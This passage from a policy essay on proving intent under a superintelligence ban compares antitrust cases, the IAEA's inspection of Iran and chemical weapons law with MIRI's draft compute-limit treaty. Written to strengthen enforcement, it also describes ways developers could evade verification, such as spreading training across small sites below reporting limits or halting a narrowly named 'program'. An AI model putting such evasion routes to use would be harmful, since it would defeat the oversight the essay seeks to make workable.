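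Evidence of intent matters in this scheme only as far as it helps the court understand the likely effect of the conduct. For example, programmers using Microsoft's tools for the Java language unknowingly produced programs that worked only on Windows. In an internal document, Microsoft stated the goal of killing "cross-platform Java". The judges used such documents to confirm that Microsoft meant to deceive the programmers and expected the deception to work.

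The same judgment shows that intent alone is not enough to prove attempted monopolization. The trial judge had also found that Microsoft attempted to monopolize the browser market. Abundant evidence showed that Microsoft wanted to beat Netscape, but the D.C. Circuit reversed the finding because the government had not properly defined a browser market or shown that barriers to entry would protect a monopoly in it.

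Microsoft had also built its own browser into Windows, a design that could both improve the product and exclude a rival. This is probably antitrust law's nearest equivalent to dual-purpose research, but it offers limited help. Smith (2012) called the law on such redesigns "substantially unsettled".

In *Reimagining Merger Analysis to Include Intent* (2022), the law professor Marina Lao defends a larger role for intent, particularly when a dominant platform buys a young rival. Conventional merger analysis relies on numbers, such as a forecast rise in prices, which are hard to produce if the product is free and the rival is two years old. Executives who know the industry and are about to spend a billion dollars on the purchase may predict the rival's future better than an economist can. Lao also wrote a chapter on reviving the role of intent in cases about digital platforms for the Washington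 Center for Equitable Growth's *Judging Big Tech* (2022).

Despite their apparent disagreement, Lao and the Microsoft judges both treat intent as evidence of what is likely to happen. They differ on how much to rely on it when there is little other evidence. Like executives, AI developers have inside knowledge, since they know their unreleased models better than anyone outside. But they have no earlier case of a lab reaching superintelligence to learn from, whereas an executive buying a rival can learn from many earlier acquisitions.

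### What Mark Zuckerberg wrote about Instagram

Lao's main example, the Facebook case, became the most closely watched test of intent evidence. Facebook, now Meta, bought the photo app Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and the messaging app WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed both purchases, then sued in 2020, alleging that Meta had bought the companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking".

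In slides prepared for the trial, the FTC quoted a September 2011 email in which Zuckerberg called Instagram "a large and viable competitor". In February 2012 he discussed buying companies like it to "neutralize a potential competitor" and wrote that "what we're really buying is time". Emails that a congressional committee released in 2020 show that he wrote again within an hour to say he hadn't meant that Facebook would buy them to prevent competition. A court could read the second message as a sincere clarification or as an attempt to reduce the legal risk created by the first.

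His decisions are harder to explain away. Soon after agreeing to buy Instagram, he advised canceling a group of Facebook's own projects, including its rival camera app. In January 2013 he favored refusing ads from three Asian messaging companies because they were trying to "replace us", and he called the lost revenue immaterial compared with the risk. Giving up revenue to keep rivals small is better evidence of an aim than any remark about them.

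The most famous quotation, that "it is better to buy than compete", comes from a 2008 email. In the full sentence, Zuckerberg gives "network effects" as the reason, meaning that a social network becomes more useful as more people join. In his 2024 ruling, Judge James Boasberg used the sentence as evidence that network effects kept new companies out of the market. An email may therefore be more reliable as proof of a fact about the world than as proof of a motive.

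That ruling sent the case to trial. Boasberg thought the key question about the purchases was whether Instagram and WhatsApp reasonably constituted threats when Meta bought them. Meta's own belief that they did would be "highly probative", but evidence that they could not have grown into real competitors would "cut heavily" against it. The parties also disputed Meta's claim that the purchases benefited users. *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Reply Memorandum of Law* (2024) argued that Meta's real motives mattered in deciding whether this justification was a pretext.

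### Why the emails did not decide the case

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Boasberg ruled for Meta because it had no monopoly, so he did not have to decide what Zuckerberg intended. He issued the decision in November, after a trial of more than six weeks. The statute the FTC sued under allows an injunction against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so he required proof of current monopoly power. By 2025, only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, went to content from friends. They spent most of their time on both apps watching videos much like those on TikTok and YouTube, so Boasberg put all four apps in one market.

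The FTC appealed in January 2026. It argued in its opening brief that no other court had required proof of a violation at the time of the decision (MLex, *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta*, 2026). The appeals court had not scheduled a hearing when the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Meta in late August. The FTC was still pressing its case in October (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

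Drafters of a superintelligence ban can avoid this problem by making violations a crime. If a regulator could act only against a developer that "is violating" the ban, a lab might drop its automation project during a five-year lawsuit, and the court would have nothing left to forbid. A criminal charge concerns what the accused did at the time, so later changes would matter less.

Intent did not decide the government's successful case against Google either. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search, largely by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. He did not need to find that Google meant to harm competition, and he declined to penalize it for deleted employee chats because doing so would not have changed his view of its liability. Google's internal documents still counted against it, because they estimated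 how many searches and how much revenue it would lose without the default position on Apple's browser, and Mehta used such estimates to judge what the payments achieved. Both sides have appealed and jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Conduct, aim and nearness under a superintelligence ban

The rule that carries over from these cases is that evidence of intent should work beside an independent test of conduct and, for attempts, a test of how near the result is. A ban built on that model might look like this:

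| Element | Attempted monopolization | Attempt to build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Excluding rivals other than by competing well | Work that makes little sense as ordinary product development, or that the law names as a precursor |
| Specific intent | The aim of gaining a monopoly | The aim of building a system that meets the law's definition |
| Dangerous probability | Market share, and barriers that keep rivals out | Test results, the pace of improvement, and the chips and staff for the remaining steps |

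For the conduct test, a court could borrow the idea of sacrifice from predatory pricing. Suppose the example company spends $3 billion on its automation team, and its own forecasts say that faster research will add at most $1 billion to the value of its science products. The company would have to explain the other $2 billion, but the explanation might be innocent. Easterbrook pointed out that new magazines lose money for years without threatening anyone with a monopoly, and AI companies also spend heavily on products that may never be profitable.

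Antitrust law also allows a company to become a monopoly by competing well, so a court can ask whether its conduct was competition "on the merits". But a ban permits no route to superintelligence, and because so much of the work is dual-purpose, a court has no obvious standard of proper conduct unless the legislature writes one.

A clear benefit of a dangerous-probability test is that it would spare people who want to build superintelligence but have no real chance of doing so. A ban that required only purpose would cover them.

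But nearness to a monopoly is much easier to measure. One federal appeals court suggested in 1992 that judges should presumptively reject attempt claims against companies with less than 30 percent of a market, and should treat a share above 50 percent as enough if the plaintiff proves the other elements. A company's share depends on how the court defines the market. Rose Acre had about 1 percent of national egg production but processed 23 percent of Indiana's eggs. The FTC put Meta's share of monthly users at 78 percent by leaving out TikTok and YouTube. Once the court has defined the market, however, economists can calculate the share from production or user counts.

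Nobody can measure how close a lab is to superintelligence in this way. Experts can measure what a model does today and how fast it has improved, but they disagree about which abilities are still missing and whether current methods will supply them. Suppose one witness says a lab has a 40 percent chance of succeeding within three years and another says 2 percent. A civil court could choose the more persuasive witness. A criminal jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that the probability was dangerous, and an honest jury might never reach that certainty.

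The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. A failed attempt at predatory pricing leaves customers with cheap eggs, so a court can wait until a monopoly is close. Supporters of a ban fear that once superintelligence is close it may be too late to stop it, so they could reasonably ask for a much lower threshold of nearness than antitrust courts use, or for none at all. Either choice would put more weight on proof of aim, the part of the case that antitrust judges trust least.

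The example company's memo would be most useful to a prosecutor if it went beyond "We should build superintelligence" to a forecast, such as "At this rate, the automation team gets us there in 18 months." The forecast would be evidence of how close the company was to superintelligence as well as of the author's aim, and it would come from someone who had seen the models. On Boasberg's approach, a court should take such a forecast seriously but check it against what the models could do. If the models still failed at week-long research projects, the author's confidence would prove very little about the danger.

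## Iran's nuclear program: inferring a weapons aim from dual-use work

Nuclear inspectors cannot order a government to hand over its emails, as an antitrust judge can with a company. For more than 20 years, inspectors have therefore judged Iran's aims mostly from its purchases, buildings and experiments, and from documents that other governments gave them. Iran has always said its program is peaceful, and much of its nuclear work would look the same if that were true.

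### What the treaty forbids

Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Iran ratified in 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. Article III requires these states to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Article IV protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy. The treaty doesn't define "manufacture", as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) points out.

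Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that both reactors and bombs rely on. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, some research reactors use 20 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). Centrifuges can produce all three levels. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands also have enrichment plants, and few people take this as evidence that they are building bombs.

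### The Foster criteria

During the treaty negotiations, the United States had to explain what it thought "manufacture" meant. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate its answer in July 1968, which the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) reprints. Facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive "would tend to show non-compliance", although the United States did not think anyone could write a complete definition. By this standard, a state can break the treaty well before it has a bomb. Foster's two examples were building a prototype and making components that "could only have relevance" to a nuclear explosive.

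Foster also listed work that would not in itself be a violation, including uranium enrichment for a peaceful program and research on metallic plutonium, as long as both were under safeguards. But safeguards would only help to allay suspicion. An inspected plant could still be part of a violation if other facts showed a forbidden purpose.

In 2005 the State Department applied this approach and concluded that Iran had violated Article II. It cited the breadth of Iran's nuclear work, nearly 20 years of secrecy, duplicate purchasing channels, repeated failures to report to the IAEA and the lack of a reasonable economic justification. It argued that a judgment must rest on "the totality of the facts", including the state's purpose.

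Some experts do not accept that a state's apparent intentions can establish a violation. Article II forbids manufacturing a weapon but does not forbid wanting one. If purpose alone could turn enrichment into manufacture, two states with identical plants could have different legal obligations. But if purpose did not count, a state could prepare everything except the final assembly and still comply. Foster's wording is a compromise that requires both an activity and a purpose. The treaty has no court to choose between these readings, and the UN Security Council has never declared Iran in violation of it.

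### The inspectors' evidence

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared. The IAEA began investigating that fall, and its questions about weapons work became known as the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's program. It gave its answers 13 years later in the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015), which covers 12 areas. Most of the evidence falls into five categories:

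| Category | What suggested a weapon | Iran's explanation | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | A military-linked project called the AMAD Plan, with one man in charge | Denied any coordinated weapons program, but confirmed much of the information about its organizations | Before the end of 2003, Iran had a structure suitable for coordinating weapons-relevant work |
| Procurement | Attempts to buy relevant equipment, and front companies that hid the real buyer of other nuclear goods | Sanctions made normal buying difficult, and one suspicious inquiry was for conventional use | It had no information about weapons-relevant attempts after 2007 |
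| Documents | Papers describing a new payload for a missile | Disputed the authenticity of some evidence | Workshops that the papers described did exist |
| Work with some other uses | Specialized detonators and explosives | Accident prevention, the oil industry and conventional munitions | The technology was relevant to a nuclear weapon but had other uses |
| Work with no other use | Computer models of a nuclear explosive | Denied that the work took place | Iran did the modeling before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it was incomplete and fragmented |

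The last category, modeling, corresponds to Foster's single-use components. Iran offered innocent explanations for the detonators, but it could only deny that the modeling had happened. Investigators then had to determine whether the work took place rather than what it was for, which is much easier.

The inspectors tested Iran's explanations for dual-use work against dates and details. Iran said it had developed safer detonators to prevent accidents, and in 2014 it gave the IAEA a list of five accidents. The IAEA found that these accidents did not match the period of the work and had nothing to do with the detonator program. In 2015 Iran listed six more, which had happened at the right time, but at least one didn't seem to involve a detonator. Iran also confirmed that a foreign expert had worked there from 1996 to 2001. He had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons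 program, but Iran said he had come to help make nanodiamonds.

The inspectors also considered concealment. In February 2012 they asked to visit a building at the Parchin military site, where they suspected Iran had tested explosives. Satellite images then showed workers replacing parts of the building, demolishing five structures nearby and scraping the ground. When the head of the IAEA got inside in September 2015, Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Samples from the site did not support this. The IAEA concluded that Iran's changes to the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened there, but it did not say what the building had been for.

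A false explanation is evidence that someone is hiding something, but it doesn't establish what. Iran had told the IAEA years earlier that some of the agency's questions touched on secret conventional weapons and missiles, and a state might also clean up a site to protect those. At Parchin, however, suspicion of nuclear work predated the demolition and rested partly on other evidence, so the demolition strengthened an existing case.

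The IAEA concluded that Iran had carried out activities "relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some activities afterward. The work had not advanced beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with it. "Relevant to" describes what the work could contribute to, and the IAEA did not conclude that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

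### What American intelligence concluded in 2007

US intelligence agencies had been more direct about intentions. Treverton (2013), in *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities*, reproduces the main judgments of their joint assessment from November 2007, which gives a level of confidence for each:

| Judgment | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Until fall 2003, military bodies were working under government direction to develop nuclear weapons | High |
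| Iran halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003 | High |
| Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop them | Moderate to high |
| Iran had not restarted the program by mid-2007 | Moderate |
| Iran currently intended to develop nuclear weapons | "We do not know" |

The agencies were more confident about what Iran had done than about what it wanted. They warned that none of their judgments was proof and that even a high-confidence judgment could be wrong. In May 2005 they had assessed with high confidence that Iran was "determined to develop nuclear weapons". New information arrived in the first half of 2007, and by November they no longer claimed to know whether Iran intended to develop them. A prosecutor could not responsibly ask for a 20-year sentence on evidence that might change that quickly.

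The estimate's wording also caused trouble. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapons design and related work, plus secret uranium conversion and enrichment. It excluded the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian, which the United States and its allies were trying to stop through sanctions. According to Treverton, the public argument over the estimate's opening words, which President George W. Bush called "eye-popping", drew attention away from the footnote. An AI company could exploit the same ambiguity by truthfully saying that it had halted its "superintelligence program", if the term covered only one team, while its largest general models kept improving.

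A state or developer can also keep an option open without deciding to use it. If a ban required proof of purpose, a developer that deliberately stayed a few months away from superintelligence would have a reasonable defense, much as Iran could say that it had not decided to build a weapon. Drafters who consider it too dangerous to let developers get that close have to prohibit the preparations themselves.

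### "Cannot verify" and "found a weapons program"

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which represents member states, closed its discussion of the old questions in December 2015. Inspectors later found traces of processed uranium at sites Iran had not declared, and reopened some of those questions. On May 31, 2025, the IAEA told its members that three locations it had long been investigating were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, according to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) noted that the IAEA had neither named nor defined this program, but the institute identified it as Iran's crash weapons effort.

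On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement for the first time since 2005. In its resolution (IAEA, 2025), the Board cited undeclared material and activities at three locations and Iran's lack of technically credible answers. It also found that inspectors were "not able to verify that there has been no diversion of nuclear material". Neither finding meant that Iran was building a bomb. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that the agency had no information in June 2025 about a "structured systematic program" to build one. American intelligence had also publicly assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building one.

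The same agencies thought Iran could build a nuclear weapon fairly soon. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran would need "probably less than one week" to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when Israel attacked its nuclear sites on June 13. That enrichment level is far above what its power reactor or its research reactor in Tehran needs. Iran had said the material would improve its production of medical isotopes, and many outside observers thought it wanted leverage in negotiations. Iran could have built up the stockpile for leverage without deciding to build a weapon, so the mismatch with its civilian needs casts doubt on its stated purpose but does not prove any particular alternative.

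Iran made the opposite mistake in its official reply. In the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, its Permanent Mission argued that the absence of any evidence of diversion "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of its program. That absence is reassuring only if inspectors could have found evidence had it existed. They had not been able to visit Iran's centrifuge workshops since early 2021, so their failure to find anything there means very little.

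By 2026 inspectors could see much less. In June the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) listed 22 declared nuclear facilities, but during the reporting period inspectors had visited only the power plant at Bushehr. The IAEA could no longer determine the size or location of the uranium stockpile, and it could not give an assurance that the program was exclusively peaceful. It also did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan. By November 13 the agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

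Iran is not solely responsible for this loss of access. The inspectors had planned to visit the Isfahan plant on June 13, 2025, the day the bombing started. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, the IAEA stopped most of its remaining work there. Iran now says talks on monitoring can't proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany call this "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). A refusal to admit inspectors would be stronger evidence of a hidden weapons program if Iran had no other reason to refuse.

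The Board could find noncompliance without deciding whether Iran sought a weapon, because Iran had a separate duty to account for its nuclear material. ControlAI's draft of the British bill likewise punishes a developer that obstructs inspectors, whatever it was building, but far less severely than one that develops superintelligence. The lighter penalty is sensible, because failing to cooperate is weaker evidence of intent than a plan to build superintelligence.

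### Listing the suspicious work

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, now effectively defunct, banned particular activities, which reduced the need to prove intent. In Section T of the deal's first annex, Iran agreed not to use computer models to simulate nuclear explosives, and not to work on a type of neutron source useful for setting them off. It also agreed not to develop or acquire certain explosive systems and measuring equipment suitable for weapons work, unless a commission of the parties approved them for non-nuclear purposes and the work was monitored.

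If inspectors had caught Iran running such a simulation, they would not have needed to prove that its leaders had decided to build a bomb. The purpose of the explosives and measuring equipment still mattered, but Iran had to explain it before starting the work, and other governments judged the explanation. An investigator who arrives ten years later, as the IAEA did at Parchin, has a much harder job.

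Other parts of the deal banned work with civilian uses. Iran could not produce uranium metal or do research on plutonium metallurgy for 15 years, even though Foster had listed research on metallic plutonium as permitted under safeguards. Iran accepted these limits in return for sanctions relief. A legislature that bans a useful line of AI research would ask developers for a similar sacrifice, probably without offering anything in return.

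Listing banned work also doesn't help inspectors find it. In 2005 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said the agency had no mandate "to look for every computer study on weaponization", because its job was to make sure that states declared their nuclear material. Russia later disputed whether the IAEA had any authority to check compliance with Section T. AI research is almost entirely computer work, so an AI inspectorate with authority only over chips would miss much of what a list like Section T would cover.

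### Purpose, type and quantity in chemical weapons law

Chemists can use many toxic chemicals for both medicines and weapons, and no list could include every chemical that somebody might use as a poison. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, agriculture, medicine or protection against chemical attack. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The convention also lists specific chemicals, but mainly to determine what states must declare and what inspectors check.

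Chlorine isn't on those lists, because every large city uses it to clean water. Suppose a waterworks needs 50 tonnes of chlorine a year and inspectors find 5,000 tonnes in its warehouse. The quantity doesn't fit the stated purpose, so the chlorine falls outside the exception even if nobody can prove what the owner planned to do with it. A person who keeps a single bottle to gas a neighbor also has a chemical weapon under the definition, however ordinary the amount. Investigators can therefore prove a violation by showing either a forbidden aim or a quantity that doesn't fit the stated purpose.

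A definition this broad can cause trouble in criminal law. American prosecutors used a statute with nearly the same definition against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritating chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman got a minor thumb burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It did not believe Congress meant to turn a local assault into a chemical weapons crime, and it worried that the government's reading would cover household detergent. A superintelligence ban that prohibited all general AI except for approved purposes would raise the same concern about ordinary software.

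The example company would also be much harder to check than the waterworks, because nobody can calculate how much computing "general AI for science" needs the way an engineer can calculate how much chlorine a city needs. The company could justify almost any amount, since a larger model might always make better discoveries. If a developer stated a narrow purpose, such as reading X-rays, it would be easier to show that it had more computing than it needed. The quantity test therefore works only if the law also requires developers to state their purposes precisely. Otherwise, the test gives them a reason to keep those purposes vague.

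### From uranium to AI models

The best lesson for an AI investigator is probably to look for connections between activities. Iran's detonators had other uses, and fast cameras are useful in many kinds of research, but both became more suspicious when the same organization was also studying missile payloads. The example company's automation team and its memo would likewise be stronger evidence together if the memo's author directed the team, or if a plan for superintelligence included the team's budget. If the team and the memo were unrelated, combining them would prove little.

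Concealment is a less useful sign of intent for AI companies, because most of them hide their methods from competitors as a normal part of business. Lying to an inspector who is entitled to an answer is stronger evidence, and so is destroying evidence after a request for access. If the example company told regulators that its automation team only tested chemistry software, and the team's own records contradicted this, the lie would be better evidence of a hidden aim than years of ordinary secrecy.

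The comparison is weakest in the search for single-use work. A simulation of a nuclear explosive has no role in running a power station, but almost everything a lab would do to reach superintelligence would also help it build a better product. Even a test of whether a model could overpower the police might be a safety exercise. Both 2026 bills list automated AI research, but companies have good commercial reasons to do that work, so the lists are more like the ban on uranium metal than like Foster's prototype.

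A nuclear program also has a stage that ordinary AI development may lack. After producing the uranium, Iran would still have had to turn it into a weapon, which an American official estimated in 2022 would take about a year. That work needs different specialists and equipment from a power program, and presumably an order from the country's leaders. American intelligence agencies could therefore look for a decision, and in 2025 they judged that Iran's supreme leader had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. The example company might never make such a decision. It could train a slightly better research assistant for its customers every six months, until one assistant exceeded human ability at nearly everything. An investigator might then find a series of approvals for the next model, but no order to build a superintelligence.

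## The MIRI draft agreement: compute and research direction as indicators

A government can avoid searching for an order to build superintelligence by limiting something inspectors can measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) took this approach in its draft agreement, which Scher and colleagues released in November 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026. The draft bans training runs above a fixed size, regardless of the developer's purpose. It would bind countries, starting with the United States and China, and require each to control the developers on its territory.

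The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Almost no developer would admit to wanting to build such an AI, but inspectors would rarely have to apply the definition, because most of the rules concern computing and chips.

### The limits on training

The draft agreement would bar developers from using more than 10^24 operations to train a new model, a tenth of the figure that triggers the pause in the US bill. People could keep using existing models, even those above this limit, but could use no more than 10^23 operations to train them further. A small firm that adapted someone else's model would therefore only have to count the operations it used itself.

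A developer planning a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that it used only methods from an approved list. A new international technical body could then monitor the training and pause it if the model showed worrying abilities.

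Smaller runs would need no approval. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone with a larger cluster would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do. But *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows a model's abilities until after training, which may be too late. A limit on training compute avoids this problem, because developers can estimate how much they will use in advance. As with the pause in the US bill, few would cross the limit by accident, so it is fairer to punish violations without proof of intent. The draft requires each country to set penalties that deter violations, but doesn't specify what mental state must be proved.

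The example company would probably exceed the limit, and no prosecutor would need its memo to prove that.

### Where purpose and suspicion still matter

Under the definitions in Article II, unauthorized AI development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, has the same clause. Neither version gives the developer a way to disprove the assumption, so a company that exceeded the limits to train a weather-forecasting model would count as seeking superintelligence.

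The assumption adds little to the training ban, which applies anyway. It matters more under Article XII, which lets countries take "protective actions" against a country or company. These include cyberattacks, chip seizures and, as a last resort, military strikes. To take them, a country needs "credible evidence" that the target "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct activities aimed at" superintelligence, in violation of the agreement.

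If an illegal training run is under way, the attacking country can rely on Article II to establish the target's aim. Before the run starts, there is no violation, so the attacking country has to infer the target's intentions from evidence such as chip purchases or intercepted plans. The draft doesn't define credible evidence or require anyone to approve the attack in advance. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, reviews protective actions but decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself. An attack, the draft's harshest measure, therefore depends on a judgment of intent like the one about Iran that American intelligence agencies revised between 2005 and 2007.

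Scher and colleagues reply that countries will defend themselves with or without a treaty, and that explicit conditions make abuse less likely. The conditions include necessity, proportionality and a public explanation, but a country that misread its rival's intentions could believe it had met them all.

Inspections require less proof, because the council can order one on "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, which the draft defines by the risk they create rather than by anyone's intent. The country concerned would have to give access within 24 hours and could face up to 20 such inspections a year. Here too, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites.

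The research rules are harder to apply without considering purpose. Article VIII restricts improvements in training methods that would significantly advance general models toward superintelligence or sharply cut the computing power they need. It also restricts research on better AI chips and on ways to train models outside monitored facilities. Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Work on specific applications would stay legal if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

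As written, these rules mostly depend on what the research would achieve. But officials would often have to classify a project before it had any results, and the best evidence might be what the researchers said they were trying to do. A method that helps a chemistry model learn from less data, for example, might also help a general model. The draft would put auditors inside organizations whose projects are "difficult to distinguish" from restricted research, and would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways of checking such restrictions. Verifying the research ban still looks hard, and *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) called it one of the plan's weak points.

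A footnote to the draft goes further than any of its articles, suggesting that countries might extend the law on crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks" superintelligence at humanity's expense. Prosecutors would then have to prove the researcher's purpose, which they don't have to do under the training limits.

The example company's automation team would probably be doing restricted research if it was improving the training of general models. A team that stopped training and used existing models to do the research would be harder to classify. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, as of August 2025, just running existing models did not clearly seem able to advance superintelligence much. They accepted that models able to automate much of AI development would require controls on use as well. Since Anthropic now tells investors that its models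 increasingly perform its research, the draft probably needs those controls already. Inspectors would then have to find out whether a company was using the models on its chips to study molecules or to design its next model.

### Indicators of a superintelligence project

Inspectors who can visit only a few sites need a way to choose them. They could look for objective indicators, much as nuclear inspectors looked at Iran's purchases and buildings.

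Secrecy is a weak one, because most AI companies hide their methods from competitors. Outsiders often don't know how much computing went into a model, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, and Scher and colleagues could not find usable staff numbers for Anthropic or xAI. The table shows how common secrecy and six other indicators are among developers without a superintelligence aim:

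| Indicator | How common it is without a superintelligence aim | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 operations | Probably common: 50 to 100 models had passed this level by mid-2025, and about 30 had passed 10^25 | Weak |
| Share of computing spent on automating AI research | A small share is probably common, because automation cuts costs; a majority is probably rare | Strong if the share is very large |
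| Hiring | Large teams are normal: published lists of contributors run from 168 people for Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Gemini 1.5 | Weak for numbers, stronger for the jobs advertised |
| Capability targets | Nearly every developer wants a better model; few are likely to plan for one that replaces their researchers | Strong if the target is specific |
| Evaluations chosen | Safety teams and outside testers also measure whether models can do AI research | Weak unless the company rewards high scores |
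| Chip purchases beyond product demand | Probably common in a boom, when companies buy early or plan to rent chips out | Weak to moderate |
| Secrecy about methods | Common among commercial developers | Weak |

The figure for models above 10^25 operations comes from MIRI. Neither that figure nor the larger count shows how many developers were not aiming to build superintelligence, because one company can train several models and some of these companies openly want AGI. The contributor lists don't separate developers by aim either. But a run at the draft's limit costs only about $1 million, so many companies with modest ambitions could afford one.

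Capability targets can be public. OpenAI has said that it plans to develop a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIRI. Outsiders can also see data centers and job advertisements, but the stronger indicators are more often inside the company. A regulator could get better evidence by requiring every large developer to report how it divides its computing between products, safety work and automated research. Those reports would also show how common each split is, which nobody can learn by investigating only suspected developers.

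### Combining the evidence

Suppose 200 of 1,000 developers are seeking superintelligence, so a developer chosen at random has a 20 percent probability of seeking it. All the figures in this example are invented. The first indicator is a large training run, and the second is spending most of the company's computing on automating AI research.

| Evidence | Among the 200 seeking superintelligence | Among the 800 others | Probability that a developer with this evidence is seeking it |
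|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 180 (90%) | 480 (60%) | About 27% |
| Most computing spent on automation | 80 (40%) | 32 (4%) | About 71% |
| Both, if independent | 72 | About 19 | About 79% |

The strength of each indicator is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is its frequency among developers with the aim divided by its frequency among the others. The ratio is 1.5 for the large run (90 divided by 60) and 10 for the automation spending (40 divided by 4). The starting odds are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Multiplying 0.25 by 1.5 and 10 gives odds of 3.75 to 1, a probability of about 79 percent.

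The automation spending is much better evidence, even though most superintelligence projects in the example don't have it. The absence of a large run is more useful evidence than its presence. Only 20 of the 340 developers without one are seeking superintelligence, so not having one lowers the probability from 20 percent to about 6. Compute limits are therefore more useful for deciding which developers to leave alone than for proving intent.

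The result also depends heavily on the starting probability. If only 1 percent of developers were seeking superintelligence, a developer who showed both indicators would have about a 13 percent probability of seeking it. That might be enough for an inspection, but it would be far too low for a prison sentence or an airstrike.

Multiplying the ratios works only if the indicators are independent within each group. This means that among developers seeking superintelligence, those with a large training run are no more likely than the rest to spend heavily on automation, and that the same is true among developers who aren't seeking it. In practice, indicators often aren't independent because they have a common cause.

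Suppose the regulator also finds job advertisements for engineers to automate AI research, and that these appear at the same rates, 40 percent of superintelligence projects and 4 percent of others. A company that sets up a large automation team has to hire people for it, so the companies that advertise may be exactly those that spend heavily on automation. In that case, the regulator has the same 80 superintelligence projects and 32 other developers as before, and the probability is still 71 percent. Multiplying the odds by 10 for the spending and by 10 again for the advertisements would wrongly give about 96 percent.

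*Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes the same mistake, counting correlated results as independent evidence, in science that relies on generative AI. Positive results that share a model or a shortcut are correlated, so many of them together provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent results. To avoid this, a regulator should check how common the second indicator is among developers that already have the first. Large training runs, large teams, big chip orders and secrecy may all reflect a company's size, in which case all four provide little more evidence of intent than one of them alone.

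Developers seeking superintelligence would also learn to avoid the indicators. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an evader could spread thousands of chips across small sites, each below the reporting limit, and deny any prohibited purpose if inspectors found one. MIRI proposes adding a limit on memory, equal to that of 16 H100 chips, which it estimates would nearly double the evader's costs and require five times as many sites. Inspectors would still not have to prove any one site's purpose.

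### Falling compute requirements

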